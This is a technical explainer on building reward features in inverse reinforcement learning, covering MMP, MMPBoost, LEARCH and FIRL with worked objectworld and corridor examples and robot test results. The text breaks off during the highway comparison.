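# Building reward features from demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

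## Why learning a reward from demonstrations depends on features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from examples of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function, a rule that scores each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Writing the rule is often the hard part. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples of tasks that people perform easily but would find difficult to score. IRL starts instead from recordings of somebody doing the task.

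Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. Researchers have since used IRL in robotics, computer animation and cognitive science. An agent can also copy an expert's behaviour directly, without inferring its purpose. But Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the reward is generally the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. When the environment changes, an agent that has the reward can compute a new way of behaving.

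Most early IRL methods built the reward from features, measurable properties of a situation that a person chose beforehand. The quality of the result depended heavily on that choice.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL usually treats the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward r(s) for each state s. A policy picks an action in every state. Its value at a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from that state, E[r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …], and an optimal policy has the highest possible value at every state. An IRL algorithm receives the whole MDP except the reward, along with demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions that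 the expert produced.

Suppose the demonstrations are so plentiful that they show the expert's action in every state. The reward is still open. Write r and the value v as vectors with one entry per state, P for the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pₐ for the matrix that results from taking action a everywhere. The value satisfies v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it in any state, which means that for every action a

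(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) uses inequalities to characterise the large set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the inequalities, because every policy is then equally good. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions.

Several nontrivial rewards can also explain the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of an MDP with four states in which the expert keeps returning to state s₁. The expert's action there leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s₁ explains this policy, but so does a high reward at s₂ or s₃, which the expert can reach through s₁.

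Some of these differences are harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. The added terms cancel in pairs along a path, leaving only −h(s₀), which is the same for every policy. Other rewards differ from the true one in states that the demonstrations never reach, and can produce quite different behaviour there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for an expert who acts with a certain kind of randomness in a fixed environment, potential shaping and changes to the reward in states the expert never visits account for all the ambiguity.

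A difference between two rewards that is harmless in one environment can cause problems when the environment changes. If a shaping term is folded into the reward for an action, its size depends on where that action led in the original environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that demonstrations from one MDP determine the reward only up to a subspace specific to that MDP, and that the learned reward transfers only to dynamics whose identifiable subspace overlaps enough with the original one. One remedy is to collect demonstrations in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even when they do not fully determine the reward. The older remedy is to restrict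 the form of the reward.

### The linear reward

An unrestricted reward is a table with one number per state. A 32 × 32 grid needs 1,024 numbers, and if someone rearranges the objects on the grid, those numbers no longer mean anything. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun argue that a table fitted directly is unlikely to have meaningful structure and would not transfer to new state spaces.

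The usual restriction is the linear reward

r = Φw.

Φ is a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature, and w is a vector of K weights, one for each feature. The columns of Φ form the feature basis. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert maximises a reward of the form Φw with known features, so only the weights have to be learned.

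Let μ be the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors a policy encounters. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the policy's expected discounted reward is w·μ. A policy with the same μ as the expert therefore has the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. But if no weighted sum of the columns of Φ equals the true reward, a policy can match the expert on every feature and still do badly.

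The choice of Φ therefore determines which rewards a method can express, since two states with identical rows get identical rewards whatever the weights. It also determines how well the reward transfers to a new environment, where one recomputes the features for the new states and keeps the old weights. A basis can fit the demonstrations and still transfer badly. If objects of two colours happen to lie close together on the training map, a feature based on the wrong colour fits the demonstrations about as well as one based on the right colour, but it can give the wrong rewards when the objects are elsewhere. A supplied feature with no bearing on the true reward is a distractor feature.

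### Objectworld and the simulated highway

Two small simulated environments recur in this literature, and in both the experimenter knows the true reward. Objectworld is an N × N grid with coloured objects in random cells. The agent can step in any of four directions or stay still, and with probability 0.3 it moves in a random direction instead. In the version of Levine and colleagues, every object has an inner and an outer colour out of C possible colours. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. The inner colours and the remaining outer colours are distractors. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simplified this to one colour per object and set the three rewards to 1, −2 and 0.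 *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses 1, −1 and 0, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

In the simulated highway, a driver moves along three lanes at speeds from 1 to 4, while all other vehicles travel at speed 1. Each of those vehicles is either police or civilian, and either a car or a motorcycle. In Choi and Kim's version, lane and speed changes fail with probability 0.3. Their expert drives as fast as possible but avoids speeds 3 and 4 within distance 2 of a police vehicle. An earlier highway by Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) had a "lawful" driver, who did not speed in the right lane, and an "outlaw" driver, who sped except near police. Levine and colleagues showed the learned policies on a stretch of road not used in training.

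The standard score in both environments is the expected value difference (EVD). One computes the optimal policy for the learned reward, measures what that policy earns under the true reward, and subtracts the result from what the truly optimal policy earns. Choi and Kim average the difference over all states:

EVD = (1/|S|) Σₛ [v∗(s) − v′(s)],

where v∗ is the value of the optimal policy, v′ is the value of the policy from the learned reward, and the true reward determines both. An EVD of zero does not mean that the algorithm recovered the true reward. A learned reward that differs from it only in scale also has an EVD of zero.

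The expected value difference (EVD) in a transfer environment, a new random environment not used in learning, is more informative than the EVD in training. Levine and colleagues tested every learned reward in four transfer environments. Their own method models the reward as a smooth nonlinear function of the features. On the highway, it improved on earlier methods only modestly in the training environments but by a large margin in the transfer environments. They concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the wrong features.

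### A reward that no weighted sum can express

A linear method cannot represent Choi and Kim's objectworld reward even when a person supplies all the right properties. These properties are A, which is 1 within 3 cells of colour 1 and 0 elsewhere, and B, which is 1 within 2 cells of colour 2 and 0 elsewhere. With them, a linear method can only represent rewards of the form pA + qB + c, and no choice of p, q and c gives the objectworld reward.

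| State is near | A | B | True reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| colour 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | q + c |
| colour 1 only | 1 | 0 | −2 | p + c |
| both colours | 1 | 1 | 1 | p + q + c |

Solving the rows in order gives c = 0, q = 0 and p = −2, which makes the last row −2 instead of 1.

The scale of a reward does not matter, but a weighted sum of these features cannot get even the order of the states right. A state near both colours must rank above a state near colour 2 only, which requires p > 0, while a state near colour 1 only must rank below a state near neither, which requires p < 0. Finer distance tests do not help. As long as each feature depends on the distance to a single colour, every weighted sum in a two-colour world has the form f(d₁) + g(d₂), and the same four cases rule it out. As a result, a linear method could not capture the objectworld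 reward well in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), while two nonlinear methods came much closer.

Two logical conjunctions solve the problem. A weight of 1 on "A and B" and −2 on "A and not B" reproduces all four rows without a constant. A weight of −2 on "A" and 3 on "A and B" does too, so even a correct feature basis is not unique. The highway example also needs a conjunction, because speed is bad only in combination with police.

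### Atomic and composite features

A and B are atomic features, which are simple properties of a state that a person supplies before learning starts. The algorithm builds composite features, such as "A and not B", usually by joining atomic features with a logical "and" and negating some of them. The reward is nonlinear in the atomic features but linear in the composite ones, so r = Φw still holds when the columns of Φ are composite features.

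Composite features can also express "or". Choi and Kim's highway has separate distance features for police cars and police motorcycles, and the expert avoids speeding near either. Two conjunctions capture this rule. The first, "fast", carries a penalty, and the second, "fast, and no police car near, and no police motorcycle near", carries an equal bonus that cancels it.

There are too many conjunctions to give them all to a linear method and learn a weight for each. Each of M atomic features can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated, or be absent, which gives 3^M conjunctions. A and B give nine, including the empty conjunction, which holds everywhere. Choi and Kim's highway has 31 atomic features (4 for speed, 3 for lane, 24 for distances), which give 3³¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, conjunctions. Their objectworld has one feature for each pairing of a colour with a distance from 1 to N,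 so four colours on a 32 × 32 grid give 128 features and about 10⁶¹ conjunctions.

3^M is a loose upper limit here because some conjunctions are equivalent, as "closer than 3 and closer than 9" is to "closer than 3". Removing such duplicates leaves roughly 10¹¹ distinct conditions on the four distances in objectworld, still far too many for a table with 1,024 rows. An algorithm has to search for the few conjunctions that matter. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which searches with regression trees. Choi and Kim's BNP-FIRL searches by sampling from a probability distribution over formulas.

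The number of composite features the reward needs is also unknown in advance. A nonparametric method infers this number, K, from the data, along with the features and their weights. Despite its name, a nonparametric model has many parameters, but their number isn't fixed.

The person has less work to do, but still has to list every atomic feature that might affect the reward, because two states that agree on every atomic feature get the same reward under every formula. Choi and Kim call it a small assumption that this list is complete. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, consider it impossible to specify all relevant features in advance for real-world tasks. The assumption is safe in objectworld, where the experimenters built the reward from the same distances they supplied as features, but much less safe when the demonstrator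 is a human driver.

### Optimal and noisy experts

Which rewards fit the demonstrations depends on how good we assume the expert is. The strict assumption is that the expert always acts optimally. Let Q∗(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Each recorded pair (s, a) then requires Q∗(s, a) to be at least as large as Q∗(s, b) for every other action b. This applies to the expert's mistakes too, so the algorithm has to distort the reward to fit them. When Levine and colleagues gave FIRL demonstrations from an imperfect expert in objectworld, it learned an overly complex reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

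Ramachandran and Amir replaced the requirement with a probability. In their softmax model, also called the Boltzmann model, an expert in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(η Q∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q∗(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and η expresses confidence in the expert. If two actions differ in value by 1, the expert picks the better one 73% of the time at η = 1 and more than 99% of the time at η = 5. At η = 0 the choice is random. The probability of a whole set of demonstrations is the product over all recorded steps, so a mistake lowers the probability of the true reward without ruling it out.

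The model also removes some of the ambiguity. Under a reward of zero everywhere, each of objectworld's five actions has probability 1/5 at every step, so a path of 20 steps has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. A reward that gives each observed action a probability of 0.9 raises the path's probability to about 0.12. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, because shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount and the shift cancels in the fraction. The reward's scale also can't be separated from η, since doubling either has the same effect.

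Levine and colleagues use a closely related model, the maximum entropy model, in which the Q-values account for randomness in the expert's future actions. Both models assume that the expert makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. An expert who errs at a fixed rate, regardless of how much reward is lost, fits neither model exactly.

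## MMPBoost: adding classifiers as features to a planner

MMPBoost builds composite features by training classifiers. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues described it in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007), three years before FIRL. They worked on mobile robots, whose planners search a map for the lowest-cost path from a start to a goal and so need a cost for every cell. A cost is a negative reward, so learning costs from demonstrated paths is a form of IRL.

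### Maximum margin planning

MMPBoost extends maximum margin planning (MMP), a linear method that Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) introduced in *Maximum Margin Planning*. MMP looks for weights that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than every other path, by a margin that grows with how much the other path differs from the demonstrated one.

Let ξ be a path and μ(ξ) the sum of the feature vectors of the cells on it. With weights w, the path costs w·μ(ξ). A loss L(ξ) measures how far the path strays from the demonstrated path ξᴱ. In the simplest version, it is the number of cells on ξ that are not on ξᴱ. MMP requires, for every path ξ,

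w·μ(ξᴱ) ≤ w·μ(ξ) − L(ξ).

If the demonstrated path costs 10, a path with one cell outside it must cost at least 11, and a path with six cells outside it must cost at least 16. Weights of zero satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities for any behaviour, but they fail here because they give every path the same cost.

Multiplying the weights by a large number would widen every gap, so the margin only means something if the weights stay small. MMP also has to tolerate some violations, since there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint. For N demonstrated paths ξ₁, …, ξ_N it minimises

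R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ w·μ(ξᵢ) − min_ξ ( w·μ(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ) ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The bracketed term is the amount by which demonstration i falls short of its margin, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

A map has far too many paths to check one by one, but only the path ξᵢ* that minimises w·μ(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ) matters. If it satisfies the constraint, all the others do too. The robot's ordinary planner can find ξᵢ*: one subtracts the loss from the cost of each cell and runs the planner on the altered map. This is the loss-augmented map, and it makes straying from the demonstration look cheaper in training than it will be in use. MMP then takes a small step of size α:

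w ← w − α [ (1/N) Σᵢ ( μ(ξᵢ) − μ(ξᵢ*) ) + λw ].

Apart from the penalty term, a feature's cost rises if the planned path collects more of that feature than the demonstrated path does, and falls if it collects less.

In one of the 2006 tests, Ratliff and colleagues trained MMP on a single path drawn on a satellite image. In a part of the map it had not trained on, the planner kept to roads when the training path followed a road, and to tree cover when the path ran among trees. In a second test, on laser data from a helicopter, they compared MMP with a classifier that predicted the next step directly. The classifier typically got 70 to 85% of the steps right, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

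MMP still depended on features prepared by hand. For the satellite test, the researchers sorted the image into five colour classes and added blurred copies, so that each cell also carried information about its surroundings. Finding good enough features was hard in practice. On a project page titled *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues list feature selection among roboticists' most frequent complaints about machine learning.

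### The boosting loop

MMPBoost starts with the features a person supplies and repeats five steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features with MMP, and subtract the loss from the resulting costs.
2. Run the planner on these loss-augmented maps. If the features cannot express the expert's preferences, the planned paths will differ from the demonstrated ones.
3. Collect the feature vectors of the cells on both kinds of path. Label those from the planned paths +1 and those from the demonstrated paths −1.
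4. Train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output to the feature matrix Φ as a new column.

With a positive weight, the new feature raises the cost of cells that resemble the planner's mistakes and lowers the cost of cells that resemble the expert's choices. Because the classifier gives an output for any feature vector, the correction also applies to cells that neither path visited, including cells on new maps.

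In the two-colour objectworld, one such column can fix a linear reward. Atomic feature A holds near colour 1 and B near colour 2, and the true costs are 2 near colour 1 but not colour 2, −1 near both colours and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the planned paths run through cells near colour 1 but not colour 2, while the demonstrated paths keep to the other cells. A tree that tests A and then B can output h = +1 where A holds and B doesn't, and h = −1 everywhere else. The cost 1.5 − A + 1.5h is correct for all four combinations of A and B.

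### Boosting as gradient descent

Boosting builds a predictor as a sum of many simple ones, each trained to correct the sum so far. MMPBoost builds the cost function this way, and it gets its labels by treating the objective as a function of the costs themselves.

We can replace the weighted sum with an arbitrary function c(x) of a cell's feature vector x. For one demonstration, the bracket in R then becomes the total of c along the demonstrated path minus the loss-augmented total along the planned path. Raising c slightly at a point x increases this difference once for each time the demonstrated path meets x and decreases it once for each time the planned path does. Steepest descent therefore lowers c at points on the demonstrated path and raises it at points on the planned path. The two changes cancel at points that both paths meet equally often.

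This gradient is useless as it stands, because it changes the cost only at isolated points. The algorithm therefore picks, from a set H of simple functions, the one that agrees with it best:

h = argmax over H of [ Σ h(x) over planned cells − Σ h(x) over demonstrated cells ].

If every function in H outputs only +1 or −1, this is the same as training a classifier on the labels from step 3. Ordinary gradient boosting would then add a small multiple of h to the cost and continue. MMPBoost instead treats h as a feature and refits all the weights.

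### Tests on overhead images, driving and footsteps

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMPBoost on three problems. In the first, a person drew paths on an overhead grayscale image. The features were the raw image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The classifiers were regression trees with 10 leaves. Plain MMP found a cost map that was almost uniformly high, so its planner took straight lines. MMPBoost did much better on a held-out region, and the first feature it built was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also outperformed plain MMP when MMP was given extra hand-designed features for this kind of image.

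The second problem was avoiding obstacles while driving off-road. An experienced operator drove a large robot by remote control for several kilometres, and the researchers cut the logs into 301 examples. They treated the next 10 metres driven as the operator's intended path. The features of each nearby cell included its slope, its colour and the density of laser returns at various heights. MMPBoost started from the feature maps of the robot's existing cost system, which had taken weeks of field testing to tune. After a few rounds of boosting, MMPBoost's average loss was clearly lower than that system's. The paper describes no held-out examples for this comparison, so part of the gain may be overfitting.

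In the third problem, the demonstrator was a footstep planner for legged robots, which finds good routes over rough ground but is slow because it has to consider every foot placement. The researchers ran it over random terrain and recorded how the robot's body moved. MMPBoost then learned costs from height maps so that a simple two-dimensional planner would reproduce the body's route. The simple planner served as a heuristic for the footstep planner, estimating the remaining cost to steer its search towards the goal.

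The researchers compared the learned heuristic with the straight-line distance to the goal and with a two-dimensional planner that used hand-designed costs, on the biped HRP-2 and the quadruped LittleDog. "Inflated" means they multiplied the heuristic by about 2.5, a common setting that speeds up the search but can lead to worse paths. Best-first search follows the heuristic alone.

| Robot and search | Compared with | Speedup, mean (standard deviation) | Mean difference in path cost |
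|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, not inflated | straight line | 123.39 (270.97) | +0.91 |
| Biped, not inflated | hand-designed | 20.31 (33.11) | −0.69 |
| Biped, inflated | straight line | 10.55 (17.51) | +9.82 |
| Biped, inflated | hand-designed | 11.26 (32.07) | +2.55 |
| Biped, best-first | straight line | 272.99 (1601.62) | −609.66 |
| Biped, best-first | hand-designed | 6.4 (17.85) | +3.42 |
| Quadruped, inflated | straight line | 2.19 (2.24) | +3.69 |
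| Quadruped, inflated | hand-designed | 3.51 (4.11) | −4.34 |

The speedup is the average ratio of nodes searched, and a negative difference in cost favours MMPBoost. Most of the standard deviations exceed the means, so cases in which the other heuristic got stuck strongly affect the averages. At the common inflated setting, the learned heuristic was 2 to 11 times faster, but its paths had somewhat higher costs in three of the four comparisons.

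### LEARCH

The successor to MMPBoost is LEARCH ("learning to search"), which Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell presented in *Learning to Search* (2009). They explain that MMPBoost refitted its weights in every round because planners such as A* need positive costs, and the linear fit was a way to guarantee them. But this refitting made the algorithm harder to implement and slower to converge.

LEARCH drops the refit. It starts with a function s(x) = 0 and uses the cost c(x) = exp(s(x)), which is always positive. Each round plans on the loss-augmented map, trains a classifier or regressor h on the same +1 and −1 labels, and updates s ← s + αh. Adding to s multiplies the cost, so costs can quickly differ by large factors. LEARCH has no explicit complexity penalty, but stopping early serves the same purpose.

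In the 2009 paper, Ratliff and colleagues trained LEARCH with linear regressors, using only blurred copies of a grayscale image as features. This version makes the cost the exponential of a weighted sum of the features and constructs no new ones. Within 6 rounds it had learned costs that worked well on a held-out region, while plain MMP again fell back on minimum-distance paths. Some of MMPBoost's advantage over plain MMP in the earlier overhead-image test may therefore have come from a wider range of costs rather than from the road detector.

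LEARCH can still construct features in an optional phase. It runs linear regressors until they stop making progress, then trains a single regression tree and adds its output as a feature for later linear rounds, much as MMPBoost does. This version gave the best all-round results when the researchers learned costs from overhead data for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. Using nonlinear regressors in every round often fitted the training paths better but the validation paths worse. The researchers noted that engineers' own cost functions often had a similar form, mostly linear with a few special cases.

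The Crusher tests were much larger than MMPBoost's. On a site of about 60 km², LEARCH's cost map had an average validation loss of 0.551, compared with 0.675 for an engineer's hand-tuned map. A team member not directly involved in developing the overhead costs drew the validation paths. The vehicle later drove more than 600 km with LEARCH maps in trials that the project's sponsor monitored.

In two of the field experiments, Crusher drove the same course with each map, and its onboard sensors scored the terrain it crossed. With the learned map, the total cost was 23% lower in one experiment (11,108 instead of 14,385) and 15% lower in the other (17,942 instead of 21,220), although the learned routes were 2 to 3% longer. The scores come from an engineered perception system rather than a known true cost, but the same system scored the routes from both maps.

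LEARCH also controlled footsteps more directly. An operator steered LittleDog over rocky terrain, and small neural networks learned to pick the next foothold from 961 candidates. The predicted steps favoured stable cracks in the rock, as the operator's steps had. In a simulated test with a robot hand, LEARCH trained on 22 demonstrated grasps and predicted the grasp for another object. The researchers judged both tests mainly by looking at the predictions, so they are weaker evidence than the Crusher trials.

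Human paths caused another problem. If a person draws a wide detour around an obstacle over uniform grass, cutting the corner has a lower total cost whatever the cost of grass. The updates then keep lowering the cost of grass, which spoils what the algorithm learns from other paths. The 2009 paper normalises the counts from each path so that long paths don't outweigh short ones. A further change is to compare the planned path with the lowest-cost path in a narrow corridor around the drawn one. Both changes reduced the validation loss on overhead data, as long as the corridor was not too wide.

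### What a person still supplies

Someone still has to supply the original features, the planner, the loss and the demonstrations, and choose the type and size of the classifiers. A classifier can combine height, slope and colour in ways nobody thought of, but it can't use a property missing from the map. In the driving test, the person supplied an entire set of engineered feature maps.

Nor does MMPBoost have any way to discard a distractor feature. The first linear fit uses every supplied feature, and setting the MMP update to zero shows what happens to the weights:

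w = (1/λN) Σᵢ ( μ(ξᵢ*) − μ(ξᵢ) ).

When several planned paths tie, μ(ξᵢ*) is an average over them. A feature's weight is exactly zero only if its average total is the same on the planned and demonstrated paths. With a few demonstrations and many distractors, chance differences are almost certain, and each one produces a nonzero weight. Later rounds can change that weight and add columns, but they never remove a column.

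The trees are more selective, since a tree with 10 leaves contains at most nine tests. Levine and colleagues tried to exploit this by starting MMPBoost with a single feature and letting the trees draw on all the others. They found the change insufficient, and on the simulated highway both versions did worse than FIRL. They attribute this to the classifiers, each of which compares only the cells on two sets of paths and so cannot account for how a new feature affects the rest of the state space.

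LEARCH avoids the initial linear fit if it uses trees throughout, but not in the mostly linear version that worked best on Crusher. Exponentiated updates are known to work well with many irrelevant features when they act on a weight vector. In LEARCH they act on the cost at each point of the feature space, which favours giving a few kinds of terrain very high costs but does not remove any supplied feature.

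## FIRL: growing features with regression trees

FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) rebuilds its features in every round, so it can drop those that no longer help. Levine and colleagues describe its input as an MDP without the reward, demonstrations from an optimal expert, and a large collection of atomic features, many of which may be distractors. It returns a reward and the composite features used to define it. These features are logical formulas over the atomic features, so the reward can transfer to any new environment where the atomic features still make sense.

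FIRL alternates between two steps. The optimisation step finds a reward that explains the demonstrations and that the current features can closely approximate. The fitting step then grows a regression tree to predict that reward. The tree splits the states by yes/no tests and predicts one constant in each leaf, and these leaves become the new features.

### The optimisation step

Each leaf feature is 1 for the states in its leaf and 0 for all others, so a weighted sum of these features gives every state in a leaf the same reward. Of the rewards that can be expressed this way, the closest to a given r in squared distance is r̄, which gives each state the average of r over its leaf.

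The optimisation step is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. For a reward that depends only on the state, a program of this kind has two unknowns per state, the reward r(s) and the value v(s), and minimises

Σₛ (r(s) − r̄(s))²

subject to

- v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every demonstrated pair (s, a),
- v(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′) + ε for every other action b in a demonstrated state,
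- v(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′) for every action b in the remaining states,

where the sums run over the next states s′. The equality makes the value of a demonstrated state equal to what the expert's action earns there. The inequality below it makes every alternative worse by at least a margin ε. Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all the constraints.

The last line covers states that the expert never visited. The true optimal value there is the maximum over all actions, but an equality with a maximum is not a linear constraint. The program can only require v to be at least the value of each action, so v may overstate the value of an unvisited state. If a demonstration stops just before such a state, the program can make the expert's last move look good by inflating v instead of finding a suitable reward. Running an ordinary planner on the learned reward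 reveals this, because the planner computes the true values.

The program covers all states at once, unlike MMPBoost's classifiers. On a 32 × 32 objectworld with five actions, it has 2,048 unknowns and 5,120 constraints.

### The fitting step

The fitting step uses the atomic features, which play no part in the optimisation step, as the tests in a regression tree. The algorithm starts with all states in one group. It tries each atomic feature as a test, keeps the one that most reduces the squared error of predicting each state's reward by its group's average, and splits the resulting groups in the same way. Each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction such as "A and not B". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the result as a minimal tree whose conjunctions make the reward consistent with the demonstrated behaviour.

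A tree could keep splitting until every state had its own leaf, so FIRL needs a rule for stopping. Yoshinaga and Arai (2016), in *Improving Learning Efficiency of Apprenticeship Learning by Mutual Improvement of Reward Function and State Representation*, give pseudocode that replaces the rewards in each leaf with their average and computes the optimal policy for the changed reward. If that policy still agrees with the demonstrations, the algorithm keeps the average and stops splitting the leaf. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the rule more loosely, as choosing a subtree without a significant loss in regression fit. The two rules can disagree, because differences in reward that don't affect the policy still count as regression error.

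The pseudocode also merges two leaves into one feature if they have equal rewards and an action can lead from a state in one to a state in the other. The tree therefore splits features that are too coarse, and merging combines those that are needlessly fine. The pseudocode runs the whole loop "a sufficient number of times" and has no test for convergence.

### The loop on a corridor

A corridor of ten cells shows why FIRL needs more than one round. The agent can stay in its cell or step to a neighbouring one. The expert walks from cell 1 to cell 10 and stays there. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.9, the constraints require v to rise by at least 1 from each cell to the next.

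FIRL starts with an empty feature set, which the pseudocode represents as one feature that holds in every state. The program therefore finds the reward closest to constant that satisfies the constraints. A person would probably suggest the same reward in cells 1 to 9 and a higher one in cell 10. Because the effect of cell 10's reward shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each step away from it, that reward must be 1/0.9⁸, or about 2.32, higher than the rest. The squared distance from this suggested reward to the nearest constant is 4.86.

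The program's solution has a squared distance of only 2.35. Its reward rises by about 0.7 along the first eight cells, barely changes in the ninth and rises by about 1.15 in the last. This reward explains the demonstration, but it spreads the credit for reaching the end over the whole corridor.

Suppose the atomic features are "last cell" and the distractor "even-numbered cell". Splitting on "last cell" reduces the squared error by 1.85, compared with 0.23 for the distractor, so the first split is on "last cell". If cell 1 started at 0, averaging within the two leaves gives a reward of about 0.38 in cells 1 to 9 and 1.82 in cell 10. The best policy for this reward is to walk to the end and stay, which matches the expert, so splitting stops. A squared error of 0.50 remains, and a rule based only on regression fit might have gone on to split on the distractor.

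In the next round, the program has two features. A reward that is constant except in cell 10 now has a distance of zero, so the program returns a reward of that form. The features have not changed, so further rounds would change nothing.

### A tree for the objectworld reward

The linear methods failed on a reward that a regression tree can represent with three leaves. A state is worth −2 near colour 1 only, 1 near both colours and 0 otherwise. A and B stand for being near colours 1 and 2. Suppose the optimisation step has found the true reward on a map of 100 cells, with 50 near neither colour, 20 near colour 2 only, 20 near colour 1 only and 10 near both.

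The average reward is −0.3, and the total squared error around it is 81. Splitting on A reduces the error to 60, all of it in the 30 cells where A holds, which have an average reward of −1. The other 70 cells all have a reward of 0. Splitting on B would leave an error of 63.8, so the tree tests A first. It then tests B in the cells where A holds, which reduces the error to zero. A distractor that held in half of the cells of each kind would not have reduced the error at either split.

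| State is near | A | B | Leaf "not A" | Leaf "A and not B" | Leaf "A and B" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| colour 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| colour 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| both colours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has a 1 in exactly one leaf column, because a state takes one branch at every test. The weight of each leaf is therefore the reward of its states, so the three weights are 0, −2 and 1.

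On a map with different proportions, the tree might test B first. It would then have to test A on both branches, giving four leaves. Two of these, "not B and not A" and "B and not A", have a reward of 0, and the merging rule can combine them into "not A" if the agent can step from one kind of cell to the other.

### An independent test on a small grid

Yoshinaga and Arai ran their version of FIRL on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent with four moves had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. In one demonstration the expert kept to the wall, and in the other it went diagonally. They split the grid by row and column in a fixed order, so there were no distractors and no choice of test. They took the initial reward from Abbeel and Ng's method.

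They mainly wanted to know whether the learned features could replace the original cells. The agent learned a policy by trial and error while treating all the cells in a feature as one state. They counted the episodes it needed to find the shortest path and averaged ten runs for each case.

| Demonstration | Method | Episodes (standard deviation) | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | Abbeel and Ng | 2,076.9 (65.6) | 64.0 |
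| Along the wall | FIRL | 2,198.9 (142.5) | 55.3 |
| Along the wall | modified FIRL | 45.6 (23.4) | 14.4 |
| Diagonal | Abbeel and Ng | 2,425.1 (109.1) | 64.0 |
| Diagonal | FIRL | 2,254.8 (167.0) | 53.0 |
| Diagonal | modified FIRL | 2,693.2 (109.6) | 58.7 |

Every policy reproduced the expert's path. FIRL cut the number of states by 14% and 17%, but it learned significantly more slowly along the wall, and the difference on the diagonal was not significant. The researchers attribute this to the merging rule, which compares only rewards. Two cells with equal rewards may need different moves, and an agent that cannot tell them apart learns slowly.

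Their modified version merges two features only if they also have the same best action. It stops splitting a feature once the policy matches the demonstration within that feature, without waiting for it to match everywhere. This worked very well along the wall, where the same move is right for many cells in a row, and badly on the diagonal, where the right move changes at every step.

The slow learning isn't a defect of the reward itself, because FIRL uses its features only to express the reward, and a planner can still work with the original states. FIRL also depended on the initial reward in this test. When the researchers started with a reward only at the goal, FIRL reproduced the wall path in 2 of 10 runs and the diagonal path in none. The initial reward plays no part in the quadratic program above, so this sensitivity may come from their implementation.

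### The highway comparison

FIRL's main advantage over MMP and MMPBoost should appear when many atomic features are distractors. Levine and colleagues tested this on the simulated highway with the "lawful" and "outlaw" drivers as experts.

They compared FIRL with plain MMP, Abbeel and Ng's method, a random baseline and three versions of MMPBoost. Besides the standard version, they tested MMPBoost S, which started with only the speed 1 feature, and MMPBoost L, which started with only the middle lane feature. All three used trees of depth 5. The standard version ran for 8 rounds, and the other two ran for 16 because they started with fewer features.

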